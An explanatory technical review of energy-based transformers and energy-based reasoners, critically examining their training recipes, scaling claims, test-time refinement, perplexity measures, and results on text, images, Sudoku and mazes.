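Training can also become unstable. Gladstone and colleagues could not get past two or three refinement steps, because each additional step lengthens the chain of gradients. The step size is the most sensitive setting. They used about 500 for most of the text runs and 30,000 for video, and the gradients kept growing during training when the value was too small. This is probably because the candidate has to move a certain distance in two steps, so a smaller step size forces the network to learn a steeper energy landscape.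 In *Energy-based Transformers*, Innocenti was surprised that Gladstone's group managed to train such a complicated model and called the amount of tuning "non-trivial".

### Two recipes, S1 and S2

Gladstone and colleagues trained EBTs in two ways, which they named S1 and S2 after psychology's terms for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. S1 is meant to keep training stable, while S2 is meant to produce models that benefit from extra optimization steps at test time.

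| | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement steps in training | 2 | 2 or 3, chosen at random |
| Step size | learned, starting at 500 | about 5, varied at random |
| Where the loss applies | after every step | after the last step |
| Error signal between steps | cut | kept |
| Langevin noise and replay buffer | no | yes |

The additional measures in S2 address weaknesses of unrolled training. If a network always takes the same number of steps of the same size, it can learn a gradient that leads to the right answer even though the energy minimum is elsewhere, like the bowl with its bottom at 12 in the first section. With random step sizes and step counts, such a gradient no longer reliably reaches the answer. The replay buffer, as in IREM, provides some of the training benefit of long descents without the long chain of gradients that makes training fail. Langevin noise extends training to parts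 of the energy landscape off the direct route.

Drawing a separate random step size for every position worked, but drawing one for a whole batch of text made the weight updates erratic and hindered convergence. Of the four measures, randomizing the step size improved a model's ability to use extra steps after training the most.

Many of the pretraining comparisons used S1 models, which have none of these measures. An S1 model also receives the number of the current step as an input, so its two steps use different energy landscapes. Because the loss applies after each step, each landscape only has to supply one good correction. Belanger and colleagues had already doubted whether three steps on one landscape should count as energy minimization, and that doubt applies more strongly to S1 models. The S1 results show that a transformer can learn to predict text through the gradient of a scalar,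 but they provide little evidence about whether that scalar has its minimum at a good prediction.

Gladstone and colleagues compared the S1 and S2 recipes and found that S2 models had a higher loss but improved at the same rate or slightly faster as training increased. They take this as evidence that the S1 results carry over to S2 models.

### The pretraining results

The baseline was the Transformer++, a transformer with the refinements that have become standard since the original design, as implemented in Meta's Llama 2. Gladstone and colleagues trained both kinds of model from scratch on 256-token passages from RedPajamaV2, a collection of web text. They ran separate series that varied the amount of data, the batch size (how many passages contribute to each weight update), the number of layers and their width. Two more series scaled several of these together and compared the models by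 parameter count and by training compute. For each series, they compared how fast performance improved as the quantity grew, which they call the scaling rate.

The EBT had the higher scaling rate in all six series. The difference was over 30% for data and batch size, but Gladstone and colleagues describe it as slight for parameters and compute.

The largest differences came from small models. The data and batch-size series used the 6.18-million-parameter model. A larger check on FineWeb, another web-text collection, used what appears to be the 49-million-parameter model and about 131 billion tokens, and again showed a scaling rate up to 35% higher. The series on parameters and compute used bigger models but much less text, from about 0.9 billion tokens for the smallest model to 6.9 billion for one with 396 million parameters. According to the paper, the largest EBT has 800 million parameters.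 All the runs used the same random seed, so there is no estimate of how much the slopes would vary by chance.

For video, the models predicted each frame from the frames before it. The data were Something-Something V2, a set of short clips of people handling objects, and an existing image encoder compressed each frame to 3,136 numbers. The EBT's loss was higher than the transformer's at small sizes, but it fell more than 33% faster as the models grew wider or gained parameters. Gladstone and colleagues reported trends only for width and parameter count, which had the most regular ones. The data set is small enough that the models went through it many times, so the experiment tests how well each architecture fits a fixed set of clips rather than how efficiently it learns from fresh data.

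### A steeper slope from a worse start

A higher scaling rate means that the loss falls faster, not that it is necessarily lower. In one comparison, an S2 EBT and a transformer were trained with the same setup on about 33 billion tokens. The EBT ended with a perplexity of 33.43, against 31.36 for the transformer. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. But the EBT had lower perplexity on three of four other text sets, including 43.3 against 49.6 on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K. This suggests better generalization, though the results come from single runs of small models.

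The gap is wider at equal compute, because the EBT uses several times more compute on the same text. *Transformers Energized*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the EBT needed about ten times the compute to reach the same perplexity, in runs of up to roughly 10²⁰ operations.

Whether a steeper slope makes up for this depends on how much steeper it is. Suppose that each model's loss falls as a power of its training compute, that the EBT starts out needing ten times as much compute for the same loss, and that its exponent is r times the transformer's. The two curves meet once compute has grown by a factor G, where

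G^(1 − 1/r) = 10.

With r = 1.35, G is about 7,000, well within the range of modern training runs, but with r = 1.1 it is 10¹¹, far beyond anything foreseeable.

Gladstone and colleagues expect EBTs to do significantly better than transformers at the scale of modern foundation models, which they describe as a thousand times larger and trained on a thousand times more data, or about a million times more compute. To close a tenfold gap over that range, r would have to be at least 1.2 and stay there for six orders of magnitude beyond the measurements. But the 35% figure is for data, and the advantage in compute was only slight. Power laws also bend eventually, because text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove. The published slopes therefore don't give much reason to expect an EBT to beat a transformer that uses the same compute.

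The ICLR abstract blurs this distinction. It keeps the preprint's headline figures but omits the list of quantities behind the 35%, stating that EBTs "outperform the Transformer++ approach, scaling up to 35% faster during pretraining" (Gladstone and colleagues).

The stronger case for EBTs is that good text may run out before computing power does. A model that learns more from each token would then be worth the extra compute. But the transformer in the data series had the same number of parameters as the EBT and used far less compute. A fair test for when data is scarce would give the transformer as much compute as the EBT on the same text, for instance by making it several times larger.

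Such a test would also help explain the result. Gladstone and colleagues suggest that EBTs learn faster because checking an answer is easier than producing one. EBTs may instead learn faster simply because each prediction gets more sequential computation, passing forward and backward through all the layers twice. A transformer that ran its layers repeatedly without using an energy would have been a useful control.

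### Larger runs and other designs

Rudraraju (2026) reports in *Energy-Based Transformers* that no independent lab had published a replication ten months after the preprint. The closest thing to an independent test at larger scale is *OpenEBFM*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters on up to 10 billion tokens. Its design differs in that the energy guides one refinement step on a hidden vector, which an ordinary output layer then turns into token probabilities.

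These models predicted text better than ordinary transformers trained on the same number of tokens, and the advantage grew with model size. When trained on one of the datasets, the largest model averaged 44.7% on 19 question-answering tasks, against 39.8% for the transformer. These results, from a second group, support the idea that an energy step can help a model learn more from the same text. They don't show whether energy-based models also outperform transformers given the same compute, because the fixed-compute comparison includes only energy-based models.

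*NRGPT* (2025) stays closer to standard language models. It modifies a GPT, the usual kind of text-generating transformer, so that processing the tokens amounts to exploring an energy landscape. Under certain conditions this exploration can be proved to be gradient descent, but those conditions do not necessarily give the best-performing models.

### When many answers are right

Gladstone and colleagues acknowledge limits in the computation EBTs require, their sensitivity to settings, and the lack of runs above 800 million parameters. They also acknowledge that EBTs handle data with many valid answers poorly. In the COCO data set, for example, hundreds of images would fit a caption such as "giraffe with a long neck", and small EBTs trained to generate pictures from COCO captions often produced blurred images.

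This is the square-root problem from the first section. An energy can have separate valleys at 2 and −2, but unrolled training pairs each random starting point with whichever answer is in the training example. Half the time, a starting point near 2 is trained to move toward −2, so moving toward the middle gives the smallest average error. The two valleys merge into one, and for giraffe images, the bottom of that valley is a blend of many photographs.

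Two later projects, both involving Gladstone and Du, change the training to avoid this. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (Lee, Gladstone and Du, 2026) returns to contrastive training, which the 2025 paper had rejected as hard to scale. The wrong answers are images that the model itself produces through 40 noisy refinement steps. The model works on compressed images of 32 × 32 × 4 numbers. On ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, the 609-million-parameter version reached an FID of 3.82. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. A diffusion transformer of similar size scored 9.62, and the best diffusion model in the comparison scored 5.9.

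Those diffusion scores are without guidance, a common technique that sharpens images during generation. With it, the same two models reach 2.27 and 1.42. Lee and colleagues also trained their model to match the internal features of an existing vision network on real images. In a smaller version, this alone reduced FID from 42.8 to 19.9. Even so, the result shows that the 2025 models generated poor images because of how they were trained, and that a transformer can learn an energy with many separate minima.

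The other approach keeps unrolled training but refines several candidates from different random starts and computes the loss only on the one that ends closest to a valid answer. In the square-root example, if one candidate ends at 1.5, another at −1.2, and the answer in the data is 2, the loss uses only the first. The second is not pulled toward 2 and can stay near −2. *Explorative Modeling* (Gladstone, Ji and Du, 2026) introduced the method, and *Energy-Based Reasoners* adapts it to descent on an energy. The adapted version has been tested only on structured puzzles so far, and whether it will scale to language remains open.

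## Energy-based transformers: do more optimization steps improve the answers?

A trained energy-based transformer (EBT) can keep refining its prediction for as long as the user likes. Gladstone and colleagues gave trained models more computation and measured how much their predictions improved.

### Longer refinement and self-verification

The model can use the extra computation to run more refinement steps on one forecast, which Gladstone and colleagues call thinking longer. It can also use it for self-verification, which means generating several forecasts and keeping the one with the lowest energy. This resembles the common practice of sampling several answers from a language model and keeping the best, except that the choice is among forecasts for each token instead of among whole answers.

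More optimization steps help only if lowering the energy still improves the forecast beyond the two or three steps used in training. Self-verification needs candidates that end in different places and an energy that ranks them correctly. An energy landscape can meet either requirement without the other, so it matters whether a reported gain comes from extra steps or from self-verification.

Gladstone and colleagues ran these tests on the smallest language models they trained, which had about 6 million parameters. They trained them on about 33 billion tokens of web text using the S2 recipe, which is designed for extra optimization steps. Extra computation helped only after the models had trained on a lot of text, so with a limited budget they chose small models and more data.

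### An ablation on matching brackets

The most informative experiment removes one part of the S2 recipe at a time. It uses Dyck Languages, a BIG-bench task in which the model sees a string of brackets such as "( [ { }" and has to close the ones still open, here with "] )". Such strings are very unlike most web text. The table gives the percentage by which perplexity fell, so a negative number means it got worse. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the further fall from adding self-verification to longer refinement.

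| Training recipe | More steps | More steps and self-verification | Added by self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full S2 recipe | 7.19% | 18.7% | 12.4% |
| Without Langevin noise | 17.2% | 17.0% | −0.2% |
| Without replay buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% | 3.5% |
| Without random number of steps | 0.00% | 9.65% | 9.7% |
| Without random step size | −1.47% | 0.19% | 1.6% |

Removing the random step size from training was enough to make extra steps slightly worsen the forecasts. The likely reason is that further steps can move past the right forecast toward a minimum somewhere else, as in the example of the bowl with its bottom at 12. So having an energy is not enough for a model to benefit from more steps, and training has to produce that benefit.

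When the number of training steps was fixed, longer refinement did not help, but self-verification still reduced perplexity by almost 10%. Evidently the energy could be used to rank predictions that longer refinement could not improve.

In the full recipe, self-verification contributes more than longer refinement, but the run without Langevin noise suggests that choosing among candidates is not the stronger method. In that run, one candidate improved by 17.2%, nearly as much as the full recipe achieved with several, and choosing among candidates added nothing. Gladstone and colleagues explain that exploring the landscape less helps a single path but hurts self-verification. The noise-free model probably reaches much the same forecast from every start, which leaves nothing to choose between. With noise, the forecasts vary more and are worse on average, and self-verification picks out the good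 ones.

If that is right, much of the 12.4% only offsets the harm done by the noise. The full recipe refines several candidates and has a perplexity about 1.8% lower than that of a single noise-free candidate. These are single training runs on one task, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

### The 29% figure and its baseline

Gladstone and colleagues report in their ICLR abstract that extra computation improves performance "by up to 29%". The 29% comes from a plot of results averaged over four data sets: Dyck Languages, GSM8K math word problems, SQuAD reading comprehension, and a set of elementary math questions from BIG-bench. The plot combines longer refinement with self-verification. Since the improvement in the ablation never exceeded 18.7%, even on the least familiar of the four data sets, the two experiments probably used different checkpoints or amounts of computation.

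The preprint reports that EBTs improve 29% more than the Transformer++, whose improvement is zero by design because it makes one pass per token and has no way to use a second. The comparison shows that EBTs can use extra computation on a single token, but not that this is a good use of the computation.

A fairer comparison would give the ordinary transformer the same amount of computation as the EBT, most simply by making it larger. Suppose an EBT refines five candidates for three steps each. Gladstone and colleagues count this as 15 forward passes, but each step also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about 45 forward passes. With the same computation per token, one could run an ordinary transformer with 45 times as many parameters, or about 280 million instead of 6 million. That model would very likely predict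 text much better than the small EBT with all its extra steps.

The larger transformer would need more memory and training, and it would use the same amount of compute on every token. With an EBT, users could run extra steps only on the problems that need them. The size of this advantage depends on how much each step improves the answer, which is unclear from the published comparison.

The usual way to get an ordinary language model to use more computation is chain-of-thought, in which it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Gladstone and colleagues left it out because models this small did not benefit from it, and they expect it to help EBTs and ordinary models equally at larger sizes. They also argue that it is limited because each written token still gets a fixed amount of computation and one weak step can spoil the chain. An EBT could in principle use chain-of-thought and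 also refine each token. No one has yet tested whether a given amount of computation is better used to refine each token or to write more tokens.

### More training data and less familiar text

Gladstone and colleagues also report that the benefit of self-verification grows during training. Choosing the best of five candidates cut perplexity by 4–8% early on and by 10–14% later. They project this trend to the 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3, hundreds of times more text than their own models saw, and predict much larger gains. According to an appendix, however, the trend appeared on only one benchmark, Dyck Languages. They suggest that perplexity may not be a linear enough measure to reveal it on the others. The trend may also not exist on those benchmarks, and one task is a weak basis for such a long projection.

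A related, more encouraging result on ordinary web text suggests that the energy ranks forecasts better with more training data, at least over the range tested. If the energy ranks forecasts correctly, choosing from ten candidates should do at least as well on average as choosing from two. Early in training, choosing from ten sometimes did worse, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad forecast with a very low energy. With more training this happened less often, and the advantage of ten candidates over two grew.

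Extra computation also helped more on less familiar text. Gladstone and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by dividing a data set's perplexity by the perplexity on text like the training data. Their published scores give ratios of about 1.3 for GSM8K, 1.6 for SQuAD, 2.2 for the BIG-bench math questions and 3.7 for Dyck Languages. The gains rose roughly linearly with this ratio. Gladstone and colleagues compare this to people, who rely on deliberate thought mainly for problems they have not met before.

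Part of the slope may come from measuring the gain as a percentage drop in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the same proportional cut in loss lowers perplexity by a larger percentage where perplexity starts higher. A 5% cut in loss would lower perplexity by about 16% on the familiar text, where it starts at 33.4, and by about 21% on Dyck Languages, where it starts at 125.3. With only five data sets, it is hard to tell how much of the slope would remain under another measure.

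The energies also reflect difficulty. Gladstone and colleagues show examples in which easy tokens such as "the" and "but" quickly reach a low energy, while the energies of "fox" and "problem" stay high and keep changing. They suggest that a model could use this to stop early on easy tokens and continue on hard ones, though none of the gains above come from such a rule. Such a rule would have to distinguish hard tokens that more computation could find, such as the answer after "17 × 24 =", from those that no number of steps will reveal, such as the noun the writer chose after "she bought a".

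### What a fall in perplexity means

All these language results are changes in perplexity, and a lower perplexity need not mean that the model solves more problems.

The EBT's perplexity on Dyck Languages was 125.3, and an 18.7% cut would bring it to about 102. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token would then rise from 0.8% to 1.0%. A model that had learned to match brackets would be nearly certain of each closing bracket, so the EBT remains far from solving the task.

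Perplexity can also fall without any answer changing. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 50% half the time and 0.1% the other half. Its perplexity is about 45. If its forecasts become less extreme, so that the two figures are 40% and 1%, perplexity drops to about 16, but the model's first choices stay the same as long as each forecast ranks the tokens in the same order. Models are often overconfident on unfamiliar text, so a procedure that only softened their forecasts in this way could produce larger gains on less familiar text. The results don't show that EBT refinement works this way, but perplexity alone can't rule it out. A useful control would be to soften the ordinary transformer's forecasts too, which takes very little compute.

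Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of problem solving on data sets like GSM8K. It averages over many tokens, most of which are ordinary words, while the correctness of a solution may depend on a few numbers. In addition, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes.

Gladstone and colleagues chose perplexity because their models were too small to score well on many of these benchmarks, and because perplexity tends to change more smoothly than accuracy as computation increases. They could not fine-tune a large existing model because the EBT architecture does not allow it. Their largest experiment took about 1,300 hours on an A100, a data-center GPU, which is very little for language-model training.

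These are good reasons not to expect high scores on GSM8K, but less convincing reasons not to measure accuracy at all, because small models can be tested on small problems. *Energy-Based Reasoners*, for example, measures how many Sudoku puzzles an even smaller model solves completely.

### Removing noise from images

In the image experiments, Gladstone and colleagues trained an EBT and a baseline diffusion transformer to remove noise from 128 × 128 pixel photographs. The diffusion transformer can also use extra steps at test time, but it predicts the noise directly and has no energy. Both models had the same size configuration and trained for 100,000 steps.

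The training images had noise from a tenth of the way through a standard diffusion schedule, and the harder test used noise from a fifth of the way through. On the usual 1,000-step schedule, the harder test's noise has more than three times the variance. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better, and the mean squared error per pixel.

| Noise level | Diffusion transformer | EBT |
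|---|---|---|
| As in training | 26.58 dB (error 143.0) | 27.25 dB (error 122.6) |
| Higher than in training | 19.56 dB (error 718.7) | 23.29 dB (error 305.2) |

At the higher noise level, the EBT had less than half the diffusion transformer's error and used 3 forward passes instead of 300. The ICLR abstract's claim that EBTs need 99% fewer forward passes comes from this comparison. With its backward passes included, the EBT uses about as much computation as nine forward passes, so the reduction in computation is closer to 97%.

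It's less clear that the energy explains this result. The model denoised the image once, and the program then fed the output back in as a new noisy image twice. Each pass therefore had a different input and a different energy landscape, so the three passes were not successive steps down one landscape. Any denoising network can be run on its own output, and Gladstone and colleagues did this with the diffusion transformer, running it three times with 100 steps each. Comparing the EBT with a plain network trained to denoise in one pass and run three times would have shown whether descent on an energy adds anything. This EBT also did well without the S2 measures that mattered so much for text.

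The error measure probably favors the EBT as well. Many different photographs could have produced the same noisy image, and training directly on squared error pushes the EBT to predict their average. Diffusion models are designed to produce one plausible photograph, and even a perfect sampler would have twice the expected squared error of the average. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Gladstone and colleagues also found the EBT's images less blurry than the diffusion transformer's at the higher noise level.

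### Tests by other groups in 2026

Zhao and Tang (2026), in *Energy-guided Recursive Model*, tested self-verification on an EBT they trained, with the same number of layers and the same width as the small models above. They give its size as 44.86 million parameters, but most of those belong to the vocabulary. The test text came from the same web collection as the training text. They refined eight candidates and compared several ways of using them.

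| Method | Perplexity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate only | 44.189 | – |
| Candidate with the lowest energy | 44.180 | 0.020% |
| Average of the eight forecasts | 44.147 | 0.094% |
| Average combined with word statistics | 43.419 | 1.742% |

Choosing among the eight forecasts by energy gave almost no improvement. Averaging them did better, but its gain was also small, which suggests that the forecasts were nearly identical. If so, even a perfect ranking could have improved the results only slightly. Zhao and Tang's proposed method, in the last row, adds counts of which tokens followed similar passages in the training text and earlier in the same document. Its gain came mostly from these counts, not from the EBT's energy.

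This experiment differed from the earlier ones in three ways, so it is not a replication. The model trained on about 0.9 billion tokens instead of 33 billion, and the benefit of self-verification is supposed to appear only with more data. The test text was familiar, and Gladstone and colleagues found the smallest gains on familiar text. Zhao and Tang also chose a whole series of forecasts by its total energy, while the original method chooses separately for each token. Still, language models mostly handle familiar text, and the effect on it was negligible.

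An EBT with eight layers reached a perplexity of 42.166, which is 4.6% lower than with six layers. Compared roughly, the two extra layers reduced perplexity over 200 times as much as choosing among eight candidates did, and choosing among eight takes about eight times as much compute as refining one.

The closest test of task accuracy, in *OpenEBFM*, uses a different design with a single refinement step, so it doesn't show whether more steps would help. One of its 19 question-answering tasks, Dyck Languages, is scored by accuracy. For the largest models, the energy-based version got 18.3% against 18.0% for the ordinary transformer with one training corpus, 11.9% against 14.2% with another, and 16.0% against 8.4% with a third. The energy-based version was therefore not consistently better on this task, though its average over all 19 tasks was higher with each corpus.

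As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have compared how many problems an EBT and an ordinary transformer solve with equal computation, or to have shown that extra refinement steps make an EBT more accurate on language tasks. Zhao and Tang say a comparison with the Transformer++ still requires matched data and compute. The training figures give little reason to expect an EBT to win such a comparison soon. According to *Transformers Energized*, the EBT's perplexity improved only 3% faster per additional unit of computation. If that means a 3% steeper power law, the EBT would need about 10³⁴ times more computation to close the tenfold gap in training compute.

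*Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026), a post from a Stanford research group, also calls for a comparison that holds model size, data and compute equal. The group plans to begin by converting a pretrained language model into an energy-based one, so that the new model keeps what the original learned. If the conversion works, researchers could test extra refinement steps on models good enough for accuracy to be a useful measure.

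## Energy-Based Reasoners and CRAM on hard Sudoku and mazes

Puzzles test the value of extra refinement steps more clearly than perplexity, because an answer is either right or wrong. In November 2026, two groups published energy-based models that solve almost every puzzle in a large set of very hard Sudokus. One is a small transformer that lowers the energy of a hidden state. The other is a learned version of a formula from the 1980s. It trains in less than a tenth of a second, which raises doubts about how useful such puzzles are as a test.

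### The puzzles and the looped models

Both main benchmarks come from *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Sudoku-Extreme has 1,000 training puzzles and 422,786 test puzzles. A good conventional solver guesses and backtracks about 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 times for a recent set of handmade Sudokus. An answer counts only if all 81 cells are right. Maze-Hard has 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The task is to find the shortest path from start to goal, which always has a length above 110. An ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on the same examples fails completely on both benchmarks.

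The first networks to do well were looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly to a hidden state z,

z ← f(z, x),

and read the answer from the final state. Training shapes the update f directly, so there is no energy for it to lower. The original model, HRM, alternates between two networks that update at different rates. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced them with a single two-layer network called TRM and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 87.4%. EqR, from *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026), trains a similar network from random starting states with a little noise at each step. At test time it can run many times and keep the run that has settled most. FPRM, from *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026), has one hidden state and stops when another pass barely changes it.

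### Descending the energy of a hidden state

*Energy-Based Reasoners*, by William Chen and colleagues including Gladstone and Du, keeps the loop but replaces the learned update with the gradient of a learned energy. For Sudoku, the hidden state z of an Energy-Based Reasoner (EBR) has one 256-number vector for each of the 81 cells. The network adds a representation of the puzzle x to z, passes the result through two transformer layers, and turns each cell's output into one number. The sum of these 81 numbers is the energy E(z; x). A separate linear layer converts each cell's vector into a digit.

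IREM, IRED and the energy-based transformer assign an energy to the candidate answer itself. An EBR's hidden state can also hold other information, such as which digits are still possible in a cell.

In each refinement step, the program adds noise to the state, moves it against the gradient, and rescales every vector to a fixed length:

z ← Π(z̃ − α∇E(z̃; x)), where z̃ = z + σξ.

The operation Π divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For the vector (3, 4), the root mean square is √12.5, or about 3.54, so the result is (0.85, 1.13). After rescaling, all vectors with two entries lie on one circle, and all vectors with 256 entries lie on one sphere. This keeps the state from growing without limit. It also means descent can stop where the gradient is not zero, because rescaling undoes a step that points straight into or out of the sphere. Chen and colleagues therefore measure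 only the part of the gradient along the sphere, called the tangent gradient.

They group the steps into iterations of up to 21. Training on Sudoku runs at most 4 iterations before moving on to another puzzle, while testing allows up to 64 iterations, or 1,344 steps. The noise σ starts at 0.4 and falls to 0.05.

### A loss that ties stopping to correctness

A hidden state can come to rest at a wrong answer, as *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found with HRM. Chen and colleagues therefore train with two losses. The first is the usual prediction loss, applied to the last seven states of each iteration. The second, the convergence loss, depends on whether the state has stopped moving. If r is the average relative change per step at the end of an iteration, the program computes a score

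p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(δ − r)/κ)),

which is close to 1 when the state is nearly still. It then trains p to match whether the current answer is correct. For Sudoku, δ is 0.25 and κ is 0.05. If r is 0.10, then p is about 0.95, and the loss is 0.05 for a correct answer and 3.05 for a wrong one. If r is 0.40, the two losses swap. The network therefore does badly if it rests on a wrong answer or keeps moving away from a right one. When r drops below δ, training moves on to a new puzzle.

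The convergence loss discourages landscapes like the bowl with its bottom at 12, where further steps move past the right answer. But it acts only on states reached during training, so inference could still settle on a wrong answer elsewhere.

The last component is the method from *Explorative Modeling*, which trains only the best of several candidates. Chen and colleagues carry all the candidates from one iteration to the next, so a candidate that isn't trained in one iteration may be chosen in a later one.

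### Results on Sudoku

The table gives the published accuracy of each model. The number of runs is in parentheses where the model chose among several.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme, one run | Sudoku-Extreme, several runs | Maze-Hard, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27M | 55.0% | – | 74.5% |
| TRM | 5–7M | 87.4% | – | 85.3% |
| EqR | 5M | 93.0% | 99.8% (128) | – |
| FPRM | 7M | 94.2% | – | 87.0% |
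| EBR | 1.8M | 99.4% | 99.9% (5) | 87.4% |

The EBR solves more Sudoku puzzles with more refinement iterations, even far beyond the 4 used in training. With one run, it solved 92.0% of the puzzles after 8 iterations, 96.8% after 16, 98.7% after 32 and 99.4% after 64. Each doubling removed more than half of the remaining errors. Self-verification, which here meant keeping the lowest-energy result of three runs, raised accuracy to 99.85%, slightly more than EqR reached with 128 runs.

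Chen and colleagues also report that an EBR needs 345 times less inference compute than EqR at comparable accuracy. EqR's 128 runs of 64 iterations take about 210 trillion arithmetic operations per puzzle, while the EBR's eight runs, which stop early, take 0.61 trillion. Without early stopping, the eight runs take 6.6 trillion, and the ratio falls to about 32. EqR also has a stopping rule, but this comparison doesn't use it. Huang and colleagues tested that rule on a smaller set of puzzles, where it cut EqR's work by a factor of 5.8 and lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 97.4%. If the same saving applied here, the ratio with early stopping on both sides would be about 60.

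### What happens when parts are removed

Chen and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time, using a single candidate. Each row is one training run.

| Version | One run | Best of five by the model's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, one candidate in training | 98.96% | 99.79% |
| Learned update instead of energy gradient | 60.05% | 76.59% |
| No convergence loss | 45.32% | 63.12% |
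| Halting output instead of convergence loss | 92.42% | 95.56% |
| Fixed step size | 97.59% | 99.39% |
| Two candidates in training | 99.36% | 99.90% |

The largest drop comes from removing the convergence loss while keeping the energy. This loss discourages the network from settling on wrong answers and also determines when training leaves a puzzle. The halting output, borrowed from HRM and TRM, only determines when to leave, by predicting whether the current answer is correct. It restores accuracy to 92.42%, so most of the damage probably comes from training too long on puzzles the network already solves. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a looped model without an energy. When they let training leave solved puzzles early, accuracy on the training puzzles fell from 99.3% to 82.2%, but accuracy on new puzzles rose from 76.5% to 84.8%.

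The drop to 60.05% is the main evidence that the energy itself matters. Chen and colleagues replaced the gradient with a learned update and kept everything else the same, including the noise, the rescaling, the single hidden state and the convergence-based halting. But they had developed this setup for an energy, and a learned update may need a different setup. TRM, for example, scores 87.4% on Sudoku in its best form but only 74.7% with self-attention, the type of layer the EBR uses. The learned update also does less computation per step, because it needs no backward pass.

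Learned updates can do much better in a setup designed for them. FPRM reaches 94.2% with a single hidden state, and Looped Flows, which Chen and colleagues include in their comparison, reaches 97.9% from one run. The ablation shows that an energy gradient works much better than a learned update within this recipe. Across recipes, the advantage is closer to 1.5 percentage points, though the EBR is several times smaller than those two models.

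### Stopping when the gradient is small

The EBR can end a run once the size of the tangent gradient falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, runs on Sudoku-Extreme average 5.6 iterations instead of 64, which reduces computation by a factor of 10.8 with no loss of accuracy. A threshold of 1 shortens the average to 3.5 iterations and still solves 99.4% of puzzles from one run, but a threshold of 5 lowers accuracy to 74.2%.

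Such a rule is meant to stop computation early on easy puzzles and let it continue on hard ones. Hoover and colleagues retrained the model and checked this on 10,000 test puzzles, grouped by difficulty. The median amount of computation hardly varied across the groups and stayed near the minimum the procedure allows.

Some runs need many more steps than others, since a single run leaves 8% of puzzles unsolved after 8 iterations. But the random start seems to matter a good deal. Five runs of 8 iterations each leave only 0.85% unsolved, so other short runs solve most of the puzzles that one run misses. Much of the extra computation therefore makes up for unlucky starts, which is useful but different from recognizing a hard problem.

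The rule can also end a run on a wrong answer. In the tests by Hoover and colleagues, this happened on 0.21% of the puzzles where the rule ended a run. On another set of mazes, the gradient stayed near 2 even at correct answers, so a threshold of 0.2 was useless.

### Why mazes are harder for the EBR

On Maze-Hard, the EBR scores 87.4%, only 0.4 points above FPRM, and its results vary by about 1.1 points between training runs. A maze can have many equally short routes, but the benchmark accepts only one, chosen by a fixed preference among directions. If any shortest route counts, the same EBR runs score 94.1%, so over half of the apparent errors were valid answers.

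Huang and colleagues introduced Maze-Unique, in which every maze has a single solution path. Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues prefer it in *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) because its scoring does not penalize valid alternative paths. Hoover and colleagues trained an EBR on Maze-Unique with the Maze-Hard settings. It solved 89.8% of the mazes on average, compared with 92.2% for TRM, although results for both varied widely between training runs. On mazes, the EBR shows no sign of the large advantage it has on Sudoku.

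Chen and colleagues suspect that 1,000 training mazes are too few, since they did not use the rotations or relabelings that turn 1,000 Sudokus into about a million. They also found that, because the energy is a sum over cells, the network could give path cells negative values, and then a long detour had lower energy than a short route. They fixed this by forcing each cell's contribution to be positive. Sudoku does not have this problem because every complete answer fills the same number of cells.

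### Finding several valid answers

Chen and colleagues also tested whether random starts lead to different valid answers. In their version of the queens puzzle, the model has to complete a board that already has a few queens in place. Coverage is the share of valid completions it finds in 20 runs, with a limit of 20 completions per board. The EBR's coverage was 98.1% on 8 × 8 boards and 92.0% on 10 × 10 boards. The published figures for GRAM, a looped model with random updates, were 89.7% and 57.5%.

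This advantage may not be real. When Hoover and colleagues retrained both models and scored them with the EBR's evaluation program, GRAM's coverage was 97.9% and 92.9%, against 98.1% and 92.5% for the EBR. They note that GRAM's published coverage was calculated differently. That may not explain the whole gap, since Chen and colleagues found that GRAM's formula lowers their own 10 × 10 result only to 89.3%. The EBR was still more reliable in a single run on the larger boards, with 99.3% valid answers against GRAM's 88.9%.

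How training handles multiple answers matters more here than the energy. When each 8 × 8 training board had one fixed target, only 65.4% of the EBR's single answers were valid. Using two candidates raised this to 72.2%, and comparing the chosen candidate with the nearest valid solution raised it to 100%. Training also keeps the candidates from all collapsing onto one solution by not reusing a solution as a target until most of the others have been used. This is a practical answer to the square-root problem. It requires several known solutions per training problem, though two were enough to reach 90.7%.

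### Hopfield and Tank's energy

Hoover, Blayney and Whittington took a much simpler approach. Their model, Compact Reasoning Associative Memory (CRAM), uses the form of energy that Hopfield and Tank applied to optimization problems in 1985.

Hopfield and Tank's best-known example is the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. As Dehghani describes it, each unit of the network stands for one city at one position in the tour. One part of the energy is lower for shorter tours, while penalties raise the energy if a city appears twice or two cities share a position. Hopfield had shown in 1984 that units can take values between on and off without losing the guarantee that the energy never rises. The network can therefore start with its units at intermediate values and settle gradually on a tour.

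The designers had to set the penalties by hand. Penalties that were too weak gave invalid tours the lowest energy, and penalties that were too strong made the energy landscape hard to search. Even with good penalties, descent could end at a poor tour.

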